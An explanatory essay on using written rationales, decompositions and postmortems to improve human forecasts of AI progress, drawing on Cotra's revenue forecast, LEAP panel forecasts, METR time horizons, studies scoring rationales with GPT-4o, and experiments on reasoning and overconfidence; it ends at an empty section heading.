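# Written Rationales and Postmortems as Tools for Improving Forecasts of AI Progress

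## Forecasts of AI progress and three ways to learn from them

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, how widely people will use them, and how much money they will earn. The forecasters discussed here are people, not AI systems. Their forecasts are often wrong, and no one can tell from a wrong number alone which of the forecaster's beliefs was mistaken. Three possible remedies are writing down the reasons for a forecast, splitting the forecast into parts, and reviewing it in a structured way once the outcome is known.

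For example, on December 13, 2024, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast in a survey that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December revenue times twelve) would be about $17 billion at the end of 2025. It was about $30.5 billion.

Cotra reviewed this in January 2026 and found several possible explanations. One was that Cotra had misread the question as asking for total revenue over the year, which for fast-growing companies is lower than the figure it actually asked for. Total 2025 revenue did come out very close to $17 billion. But Cotra then realized that the forecast must have come from multiplying the survey's own 2024 baseline, about $4.5 billion, by a growth factor. That baseline was in the right units, so the misreading should not have affected the forecast. The baseline may have been wrong, since a friend who looked into it put the 2024 figure at about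 $6.4 billion. The growth factor may also have been too low.

The $17 billion forecast is about 3.8 times the $4.5 billion baseline, and the same factor applied to $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion. So if the friend was right, the bad baseline explains about $7 billion of the $13.5 billion shortfall, and slow assumed growth explains the rest. If the survey's baseline was right, revenue grew nearly sevenfold and the growth factor explains the whole shortfall. Of the three possible causes, only the growth factor is a belief about AI, while the others are a reading mistake and a bookkeeping error. Someone who saw only "17" next to "30.5" could not tell either of those errors from a mistaken view of AI demand. Even Cotra had to infer the method a year later from what "must have" happened.

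### Rationales, decompositions and postmortems

A *rationale* is a forecaster's written reasons for a forecast, recorded before anyone knows the outcome. It differs from a comment on a forecasting website, which anyone can post at any time and need not explain a particular forecast.

Forecasts of AI mathematics show what a rationale adds. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is about seven famous math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. In June 2026, the median answer from 17 forecasters on the public forecasting site was December 2035. The space for "key factors" was empty, and readers can't tell from the median alone what the forecasters believed.

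The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* records the reasoning of the forecaster Dan Mayland, who gave a 2% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The 2% came from the question's resolution rules rather than deep doubt about AI. On his reading, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication to do so.

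In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude model, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Under the two-year rule, neither can count before autumn 2028. The 2027 forecast will therefore probably look excellent, and a reader who sees only the number might wrongly credit it to skepticism about AI mathematics.

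A *decomposition* splits a forecast into smaller quantities or events, estimates each, and combines the estimates by a stated rule. Mayland's forecast for self-driving taxis is close to a textbook example. He started with their share of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, which was 0.27%, and assumed that it would double every year. Three doublings give 2.2% for 2027, and six give 17.3% for 2030. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which is 27 times the baseline and equivalent to tripling every year, though the experts may not have reasoned this way. Expressed as growth rates, the two forecasts differ on a single number, and the outcome will provide direct evidence about it.

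Scenarios also have parts, which are the events in a connected story about how the future might unfold. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is the best-known recent example in AI. Readers can check a scenario's events one by one, but the story doesn't include a rule for turning them into a probability or a range.

A *postmortem* is a structured review, after the outcome is known, of why a forecast was right or wrong. A scorecard only records which predictions came true. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a scorecard for a scenario. One commenter pointed out that the post could rigorously grade benchmark scores and revenue, but that the scenario's claims about alignment (whether AI systems really have the goals their developers intended) remained close to unfalsifiable. Cotra's review of the revenue forecast went further than a scorecard because it compared explanations,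 but it was an informal postmortem done from memory.

A *premortem* is an explanation, written before the outcome is known, of why a forecast might turn out wrong. For self-driving taxis, Mayland wrote that his number might prove too low because regulation was lax and Elon Musk could convert a large number of existing cars into driverless taxis at once. It might prove too high because an accident led to a regulatory backlash. One year without growth would halve his 2030 figure, to under 9%. A later postmortem can start from these possible causes, which were listed before anyone knew the outcome. That helps against *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overrate how predictable a known outcome was and to misremember one's own forecast.

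### Tournaments, surveys and scores

All three tools need forecasts that can turn out wrong, and many ordinary predictions are too vague for that. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. When such a prediction fails, the forecaster can still say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. A *forecasting tournament* prevents most of these excuses because many people give numerical probabilities on the same questions, and the organizers score them once the answers are known.

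The usual score is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. On the Millennium Prize question for 2030, Mayland gave 40% and the median expert gave 20.4%. If the event happens, Mayland scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 and the median expert scores (0.204 − 1)² = 0.63, compared with 0.16 and 0.04 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, so the 2% forecast for 2027 scores 0.0004 if the answer is no and 0.96 if it is yes.

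*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 20% chance, about one in five of them should happen. A single question is not enough to judge calibration. A forecaster can also be well calibrated but nearly useless, for example by answering every question with the long-run average.

Scores also depend on the *resolution criteria*, the written rules for deciding how a question is answered. The Metaculus question requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The question Mayland answered accepts substantial assistance if a panel of five mathematicians would agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without it. A proof that a mathematician found together with Claude could easily count for one question and not the other,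 so two forecasters with identical views about AI could get opposite scores if they answered different questions.

A few projects supply most of the evidence on these matters:

- The **Good Judgment Project**, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015. It gave the name *superforecasters* to the most accurate 2% of its participants, and the word now covers people with a record of high accuracy in past tournaments more generally.
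- The **Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT)** brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts from June to October 2022. They forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and had incentives to argue persuasively as well as to be accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.
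- The **Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP)**, which the same institute began in 2025, collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, as Tetlock and Karger (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and also surveys superforecasters and the public. Mayland's forecasts come from this panel.
- The **AI Digest survey**, run by the organization Sage, is the one Cotra answered. Its 2025 edition had eleven questions, mostly on benchmark scores and on the risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework.
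- The **Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI)**, run by the research group AI Impacts, asks researchers who have published at leading machine learning conferences when they expect various milestones.

Even the organizers can misstate what a number means. LEAP's first report presented 23% as the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers objected that the survey had not asked for a probability. A correction to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) states that the average expert thinks 23% of the panelists will say in 2030 that the rapid scenario is the closest match.

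### Models of progress

A forecast usually rests on a broader view of how AI advances. A *model of progress* is a set of beliefs about what drives AI progress that implies forecasts on many questions. It does not have to be mathematical.

**Extending benchmark trends.** The nonprofit METR measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster. The forecast's 20th percentile was about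 15 hours and its 80th was about 40.

By March, Cotra already thought this was much too conservative. A model released in February had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). In November METR updated its chart, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the frontier had reached about one working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. That is at the top of the January range. The question does not resolve until December 31, but because Cotra wrote down the steps, readers can easily see that the doubling time is the first one to check.

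The way progress is measured may also be at fault. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted across that range can mislead even if the underlying technology improves steadily.

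**Calculating from computing power.** The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a system with some ability, and how fast the supply grows through more spending, cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms. The forecast date is when the supply meets the requirement. In a hypothetical example, if the target needs 1,000 times as much effective computation as today's largest training run and the supply quadruples every year, the date is five years away. If the supply grows tenfold every year, the date is three years away. If the forecast is wrong, the error could be in the estimated requirement or in any of the growth rates.

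**Expecting slow adoption because of practical obstacles.** Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he thinks of AI as something like a battery. Capabilities charge it quickly but reach the world more slowly, because companies have to deal with regulation city by city and build physical equipment. Someone who thinks this way can accept every benchmark trend and still expect few driverless taxis in 2027.

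Mayland's forecasts don't fit on a single scale from "fast" to "slow" models of AI progress. He was well below the median expert on self-driving taxis and at about twice the median on the Millennium Prize Problems in 2030. Those answers are consistent if physical and legal obstacles are what slow AI down, because a mathematical proof, unlike a taxi service, doesn't need city permits.

People also disagree about how far benchmarks reflect ordinary work, which is a separate question from adoption. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster who predicts the METR chart correctly could therefore still be badly wrong about what AI does in an office.

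### Three meanings of "improve"

The claim that rationales, decompositions or postmortems "improve" forecasting can mean three things:

1. The same person forecasts better later.
2. Readers can better judge whom to trust.
3. The field learns which model of progress was wrong.

Each of these needs its own evidence, as the Good Judgment Project illustrates. The project randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions, and Tetlock and colleagues report that training against cognitive biases gave about a 10% advantage over no training, which is evidence that individuals can learn to forecast better. The project also found that its superforecasters kept their advantage from one year to the next, so a good track record helps readers decide whom to trust. But its largest single gain, a further 35% over simple averaging, came from better statistical methods for combining forecasts, which can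 make the crowd's forecast more accurate without improving any individual's.

None of this was designed to find out which theory of oil prices or Chinese foreign policy had failed. Tetlock and colleagues themselves ask, "When should we test theories, and when theorists?" and warn against assuming that the winners of such tournaments contribute most to scientific knowledge.

A single forecast can help in some of these ways and not in others. Mayland's discovery of the two-year rule will probably improve his Brier score, and readers may reasonably trust him more for having checked, but it teaches the field almost nothing about AI. A forecaster who writes "24 hours, because horizons double a little less than twice a year" and turns out to be far off will score badly and may never get better at forecasting. Others can still learn from the miss that the doubling time needs another look. An experiment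 that measured only later Brier scores would count this forecast as a failure.

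## What a written rationale says about a forecast's accuracy

Many questions about AI take years to resolve. Until then, a reader has only the forecast, perhaps a rationale, and sometimes the forecaster's record on other questions. If forecasts with better rationales tend to be more accurate, the reader can use the rationale to decide whom to trust. Researchers have tested this mostly on geopolitical questions, where thousands of people gave a probability with a few sentences of explanation and most questions resolved within months.

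### Earlier text studies

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) uses 55,099 forecasts from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, to compare the 500 most accurate users with the 500 least accurate. The accurate users wrote longer justifications, used more numbers, referred more to the past and hedged more. Using only the text, the paper's best program distinguished strong forecasters from weak ones 65% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the program ranked users by their first justification alone, 67 of its top 100 belonged to the more accurate half, compared with 62 when the same users were ranked by the accuracy of that first forecast.

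*Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (Kotamraju and Blanco, 2021) used the same site to test whether justifications help when combining many people's forecasts. A vote weighted by the forecasters' probabilities gave the right answer on 78.0% of the days that questions were open. A neural network that saw only the probabilities reached 78.8%, and adding the justifications and the question text raised this to 81.3%. The network beat the vote only on the hardest quarter of questions, where accuracy rose from 29% to 64%, and did worse on the rest. That jump is less impressive than it looks, because the "hardest" questions were the ones that simple votes got wrong most often, and almost any method that departed from the vote would have looked better on them.

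Kotamraju and Blanco also read 400 justifications by hand, all from days when the network was wrong. They found no logical argument in 62.5% of the justifications for wrong forecasts, but also in 47.5% of those for correct forecasts.

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, looked for two habits in forecasters' rationales. One is using a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases that shows how often an event happens. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another wrote that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which gives at least a rough starting point for estimating how often such launches happen. The other habit is *dialectical complexity*, weighing considerations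 that point in opposite directions.

Top forecasters used more comparison classes and showed more dialectical complexity in their rationales. An earlier draft, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, reports correlations with accuracy of .32 for comparison classes and .28 for dialectical complexity in the Good Judgment Project, and .18 and .20 in a 2019 tournament. In one year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters also ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. These self-reports correlated with accuracy at only .15, compared with .33 for comparison classes that a program found in the text.

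### Scoring sixty patterns of reasoning

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested many more habits at once in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They started with 424,764 rationales from the Good Judgment Project, but most were useless for this purpose. The phrase "Affirming prior forecast" alone appears more than 37,000 times. They kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words.

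The researchers defined sixty patterns of reasoning and predicted in advance whether each would be associated with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. "Inside view", for example, means analyzing the case at hand without considering precedents. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then read each rationale along with the question, its resolution criteria and the forecaster's probability, and scored every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present).

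Ten patterns were too rare to use. One was decomposition, which appeared in fewer than 1% of the rationales, so the study can't show whether splitting a forecast into parts is associated with accuracy.

To turn the other fifty scores into one number, the researchers used LASSO, a kind of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to exactly zero. The composite score is a weighted sum:

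composite = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅₀x₅₀

Each x is the score on one pattern, rescaled to make the patterns comparable, and each b is that pattern's weight. LASSO chooses weights that predict accuracy, so the composite is a prediction of accuracy. About twenty patterns kept a nonzero weight. To avoid testing the weights on the same data used to fit them, the researchers split the questions into five groups and scored each group with weights fitted on the other four. For the analysis of forecasters, they split the forecasters in the same way.

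The accuracy score for a single forecast was the Brier score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts minus the forecaster's own Brier score, so a positive score meant the forecaster beat the crowd. If the crowd is at 30% and a forecaster gives 10%, the forecaster scores 0.09 − 0.01 = +0.08 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 − 0.81 = −0.32 if it does. A forecaster's accuracy over a season was based on comparing their Brier scores with other people's on the same question and averaging across questions, so nobody could look good just by choosing easy ones.

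### How large the correlations are

The composite correlated at .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at .51 with the accuracy of forecasters. A composite built the same way from older text methods, including word counts by category and the 2022 detector for comparison classes, had correlations of .06 and .39.

A correlation of .19 is small. The composite accounts for under 4% of the variation in accuracy between forecasts (the square of the correlation), compared with 26% between forecasters. If both measures followed bell curves, the chance that the forecast with the higher composite is the more accurate of two picked at random would be ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. That gives 56% for two forecasts and, by the same formula, 67% for two forecasters. The older methods would give 52% and 63%.

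The figure for single forecasts is low because of luck. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will still score badly if it happens, and no one could predict that from the rationale. Averaging over many questions removes much of the luck, which is why the figure for forecasters is so much higher.

Karvetski and colleagues used one season's data to predict accuracy in the next, comparing the composite with the forecaster's past accuracy. For single forecasts, the composite correlated with accuracy at .16 and past accuracy at .13. For forecasters, past accuracy was the stronger predictor, at .70 compared with .55 for the composite. A reader deciding which forecasters to trust is therefore better off starting with their track records, if good ones are available.

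The composite is more useful for assessing people without a track record, but the .51 figure applies to people with at least ten rationales to average. For a single rationale from a stranger, the figure is closer to .19.

### Weak forecasts are easier to spot than the best ones

The composite score is most informative at the low end, which the correlation doesn't show. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Forecasts in the lowest group were worse than the crowd by 0.13 on the Brier scale, and those in the third-lowest group by 0.04. Accuracy rose by only 0.01 across the middle third and 0.02 across the top third. Among forecasters, the score continued to distinguish more accurate people from less accurate ones further up the scale, but the differences were again largest at the bottom.

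So a bad rationale is a useful warning, but the best-argued of several decent forecasts is probably not much more accurate than the others. This limits how much the composite can improve a crowd forecast. When the researchers took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only the ten or twenty with the best rationales, the median barely improved, because most outliers already have little effect on a median. Selecting forecasters by their average composite, rather than selecting individual forecasts, worked better.

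### The patterns that predict best and worst

The best sign of accuracy, both for single forecasts and for forecasters, was agreement between the rationale and the probability. The outcome described as likely should get the high probability, and the probability should reflect how much doubt the rationale expresses. When comparing forecasters, the next best signs were attention to the time left before the deadline and agreement with a teammate's point.

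Extreme confidence in a rationale was the worst sign for the accuracy of a single forecast, followed by confirmation bias, or citing evidence for one outcome without looking for evidence against it. The worst signs for a forecaster's overall accuracy were oversimplification, a mismatch between the rationale and the number forecast, and reliance on the inside view.

Of the patterns with a clear correlation, 21 of 23 for single forecasts and 34 of 36 for forecasters went in the direction the researchers predicted. One exception was that forecasters who complained that a situation was too complex to forecast were slightly more accurate.

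The individual weights need careful interpretation, though. Calling an outcome inevitable or impossible had the second-highest positive weight for single forecasts, even though it closely resembles extreme confidence. Each weight measures what a pattern adds once the others are in the sum, so overlapping patterns can easily get opposite signs.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4o saw the probability along with the rationale. It needed the probability to judge whether the text and number agreed, but a 99% forecast may look overconfident partly because of the number itself. The researchers tried six variations of the prompt, all of which included the probability. The .19 therefore reflects the rationale and the probability together, and the rationale alone might predict accuracy less well.

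Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the rationales, compared with 19% for statistical reasoning, and its weight was slightly negative. This matters for the study of AI progress because causal claims are not a sign of an accurate forecast, even though they can later be used to identify which belief failed.

### A test on new questions

The tournament ended in 2015, and GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so that data might have included the outcomes and led the model to give lower scores to rationales that argued for the wrong one. To check this, Karvetski and colleagues applied the composite, with the same weights, to a newer experiment whose 24 questions resolved in summer 2025. Its forecasters were different and gave ranges for quantities instead of probabilities for events.

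The correlations fell only slightly, to .16 for single forecasts and .46 for forecasters, and weak forecasters again stood out most. Memory of the outcomes can't explain these results. The 42,809 rationales covered only 24 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could still have moved the results quite a bit.

### What human readers reward

In the Good Judgment Project's last season, forecasters rated other people's rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness, following a checklist from the project's training. In the newer experiment, participants rated how much a rationale helped them update their own forecasts. The 2026 study compares both sets of ratings with the composite:

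| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project: composite | .23 | .50 |
| Good Judgment Project: human ratings | .07 | .40 |
| 2025 experiment: composite | .16 | .46 |
| 2025 experiment: human ratings | .19 | .33 |

The project's raters favored long rationales. The square root of the word count correlated at .62 with the average rating, but at −.03 with the accuracy of the same forecasts. Raters also rewarded facts, which are associated with accuracy, but they hardly penalized extreme confidence. The ratings of two people who had read the same rationales correlated at only .33 on average.

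The comparison with GPT-4o isn't quite fair, because these raters did not see the probability. In the 2025 experiment, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the composite did, even though the ratings again correlated most strongly with length. Human judgment of rationales clearly has some value, but its quality seems to depend on who is rating and what they are asked, and both sets of raters gave length too much weight.

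Forecasters who wrote more in their rationales were somewhat more accurate over a season, with a correlation of .24. This is possibly because people who keep updating their forecasts score better on the season measure, and those people may also bother to write more.

### From correlation to advice

The way accurate forecasters write may not be a good guide for other forecasters, because rationales were optional on Good Judgment Open and in the Good Judgment Project, and the people who wrote them were not typical. Project members with at least ten usable rationales in a season were 0.13 standard deviations more accurate than the average participant. A survey that requires rationales will also include people who would otherwise have written nothing, and the composite may work differently for them.

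Skilled forecasters may also write better rationales. Someone who knows a lot about North Korea will probably make a good forecast and explain it well, even if writing the explanation didn't improve the forecast.

One way around this is to compare forecasts by the same person. Zong and colleagues did this for 19 financial analysts who had each made at least 100 forecasts of company earnings. Their best program distinguished an analyst's accurate forecasts from the same analyst's inaccurate ones 64% to 71% of the time, so the text does contain information beyond its author's ability. On Good Judgment Open, more accurate people hedged more, but these analysts hedged less in their accurate forecasts than in their inaccurate ones. Perhaps analysts hedge when they know less. Either way, the Good Judgment Open result doesn't mean that forecasters should add hedges to their rationales.

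The Good Judgment Project allowed a stronger test because it randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability and others to none. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained group wrote more and used more statistics, facts and precedents, as the course had taught. The two groups' accuracy was practically the same, at −0.12 standard deviations for the trained group and −0.13 for the untrained group.

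Training may still be useful, because the sample is small and the project's own larger comparisons found a benefit. The weights suggest another explanation for this result: the course changed how people wrote, but mostly in ways that added little to the prediction of accuracy. Of the five patterns that training clearly increased, four have no weight in the composite and the fifth, statistical reasoning, has almost none. Testing whether writing down reasons makes a forecast better would take separate experiments.

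Forecasters can also learn to write for the grader. In the project's final season, some knew that the organizers would judge them on how well their rationales followed the training checklist. In the draft of the 2022 study, Karvetski and colleagues estimate that knowing this added about 21 words per rationale but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, less than half the estimated benefit of training. If forecasters knew that the composite affected their standing, they could similarly raise their scores without becoming much more accurate, since anyone can edit the text to agree with the number, and that agreement is the composite's best sign of accuracy.

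## Whether giving or reading reasons improves a forecast

The argument for making forecasters write down their reasons is that people usually settle on an answer quickly and then think mostly of what supports it. Writing is supposed to make them notice where that support is weak and remember the evidence against it, so that they revise their forecast closer to the truth. Reading the rationale should also help other people improve their own forecasts.

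Each of these steps can fail. Writers may list only the reasons they already had in mind, or list reasons against their forecast without changing it. Forecasts may also become more cautious without becoming more accurate, because people who doubt themselves tend to lower their confidence whether or not it was too high.

Whether caution improves a forecaster's Brier score depends on how often their forecasts come true. If their 90% forecasts come true only 75% of the time, they score 0.21 on average, and lowering those forecasts to 75% improves the score to 0.19. If the forecasts come true 95% of the time, the same change worsens the score from 0.05 to 0.09. We therefore can't tell from an experiment that measures only confidence whether a forecast got better.

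### Reasons against one's own answer

The classic experiments are in Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), *Reasons for Confidence*. Volunteers answered two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that their choice was right. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions normally. For the next ten, they first filled in a table with every reason they could find for and against each option.

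In the second experiment, 200 people answered thirty questions normally and thirty more with a shorter writing task. After choosing an answer, one group wrote the best reason supporting it, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

| Reasons written | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, for and against | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | .022 → .005 |
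| One supporting | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | .020 → .018 |
| One contradicting | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | .015 → .009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | .012 → .006 |

In the first experiment, calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of correct answers, fell by three quarters. The Brier score improved from 0.246, hardly better than always saying 50%, to 0.209. Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, about 4 of which came from more correct answers and the rest from lower confidence. The drop in confidence was statistically significant, but the increase in correct answers was small enough to be chance.

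The second experiment by Koriat and colleagues does not clearly support their conclusion that only contradicting reasons help. The group that wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason improved its calibration by .006, exactly as much as the group that wrote only a contradicting reason. Only one of these changes was statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the two tasks differ.

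Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, probably because people already had one in mind. This matters for surveys because a box labeled "explain your forecast" mostly invites supporting reasons. Contradicting reasons are harder to get. Of the 66 people asked for a contradicting reason, eleven wrote mostly supporting ones instead. The researchers left these eleven out of the main analysis, but the result held when they were included.

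The volunteers also made little use of the counter-reasons they wrote. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. Their confidence correlated at .66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer and at .00 with the strength of the first reason for the rejected one. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to find counter-reasons lowers confidence in general, while people still rely on supporting reasons to decide which answers they are most sure of. If so, the exercise does not make people weigh the evidence on each question much better, and an organizer could get part of the benefit by lowering everyone's confidence by a few points.

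### Attempts to repeat the result

These were trivia questions, but people's confidence about the future seems to work much the same way. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of a later project by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and others, describes three experiments by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which people predicted elections, sports results and other events in the coming month. These forecasters were about as overconfident as people answering equally hard factual questions.

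*Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that researchers have had difficulty replicating the benefit of listing reasons, and one of the two papers it cites for this is Fischhoff and MacGregor's work on forecasts. Perceptronics also reports an experiment by Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein in which people gave reasons for and against their answers and did no better. Fischhoff and Lichtenstein were two of the three researchers who originally reported the benefit.

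Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein found that naming a second possible answer reduced overconfidence, compared with asking about only one. Sieck and colleagues think people fix on whichever option feels more familiar and build a case for it. In two experiments, they had people choose an answer and then judge each option separately, as if the other were not there. For example, people would give one probability that Shakespeare was born in Stratford and another that he was born in London. Someone who gave London 40% would find it hard to stay 90% sure of Stratford. Judging the options separately reduced both confidence and overconfidence.

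Asking people to be fair seems to reduce bias much less than giving them a specific task. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies with opposite results on whether it deters murder. Students normally rate the study they agree with as better research and come away with stronger views, and telling them to be as objective as possible did not prevent this. The bias disappeared when other students had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the same method equally good if it had produced the opposite result. The experiment measured how fairly students treated evidence but did not test whether their beliefs became more accurate.

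### Premortems

In a premortem, forecasters imagine that their forecast has already failed and give reasons why. The best-known support for the method is *Back to the Future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), which found that people gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when it was described as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered much less. Management writers cite the paper for a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify the causes of future outcomes, but the experiments did not measure whether the reasons were correct.

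More reasons are useful only if they include the real cause or move the forecast in the right direction. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested premortems more directly in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They gave 178 people a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic and randomly assigned them to a premortem, one of three other ways of criticizing the plan, or a comparison group. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan the most. The researchers did not test whether the plan would have worked, so the lower confidence may have been a correction or unwarranted pessimism.

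A premortem about a plan looks only for reasons it might fail, but a forecast of a quantity can be too low or too high. A premortem about AI revenue or self-driving taxis therefore has to look for reasons in both directions, as Mayland's did. This would naturally widen the range without moving the middle, which would help forecasters whose ranges are too narrow. There seems to be no experiment that randomly assigned forecasters to do premortems and compared their Brier scores once the questions resolved.

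### When analyzing reasons makes judgments worse

Sometimes people judge better when they don't analyze their reasons. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters at *Consumer Reports* had ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted and rated the jams correlated at .55 with the tasters' ranking. Among students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, the correlation was .11.

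*Carryover effects of analytic thought on preference quality* describes a similar result for sport. Participants rated eight Olympic dives twice, half an hour apart, and analyzed their reasons only one of those times. Their ratings agreed less with the Olympic judges' scores when they analyzed their reasons, even if they had already rated the same dives without analysis.

Basketball, unlike jam and diving, has outcomes to predict. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict the eight games in one round of the US college tournament, in 1995 and again in 1996. One group listed three reasons for each prediction, and the other went with gut feeling. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful* reports that the reasons group was right 65.2% of the time and the gut-feeling group 70.4%. Always picking the betting market's favorite would have been right 78.1% of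 the time.

The experiment covered only sixteen games, and everyone in a group predicted the same ones. If analysis pushes people toward upsets, a year with more upsets could have made the reasons group look better. Five later experiments in Langbehn (2023), *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts*, also go against the finding. They showed no sign that gut feeling made forecasts more accurate, or people more confident in them, than analysis did.

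The mechanism that Halberstadt and Levine proposed is still plausible. Searching for reasons brings specific details to mind, such as an injury or a recent win, and these can draw attention away from the fact that one team has been better all season. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful* also describes research by Kiesler and colleagues in which the fans who knew the most about basketball were the worst at picking winners. Their reasons suggested that they relied on specific knowledge and neglected the teams' records.

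Kelly, in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, found that people who first predicted details of a game were worse at predicting the winner of some games, apparently because thinking about details changed which information came to mind.

People can also become less accurate but more confident in predicting their own future behavior when they analyze their reasons for acting one way or the other (Wilson and LaFleur, 1995).

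Whether giving reasons helps or hurts probably depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested this idea and found that giving reasons made people worse at judging the appeal of advertisements but better at estimating an unfamiliar quantity. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* describes a trade-off between intuition, which can be biased, and deliberate analysis, which gives people more chances to make a mistake as the problem gets more complex.

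Writing reasons should therefore help most when the forecaster can put the relevant evidence into words and check each step, as when extending METR's time horizons from a stated doubling time. Writing them is more likely to hurt the forecast when the best predictor is a base rate and the forecaster knows many vivid details. Someone who has just watched an impressive AI demonstration could easily write a persuasive paragraph about it and forget how slowly companies adopted earlier products.

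Expertise might protect people from this effect. According to Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), giving reasons doesn't distort experts' feelings in the same way, because their intuitions and explicit reasoning agree. Such agreement seems more likely in wine tasters, who have a vocabulary for what they taste, than in forecasters. Expertise may not protect forecasters, since Halberstadt and Levine's participants also considered themselves experts.

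### Answering for the process or for the result

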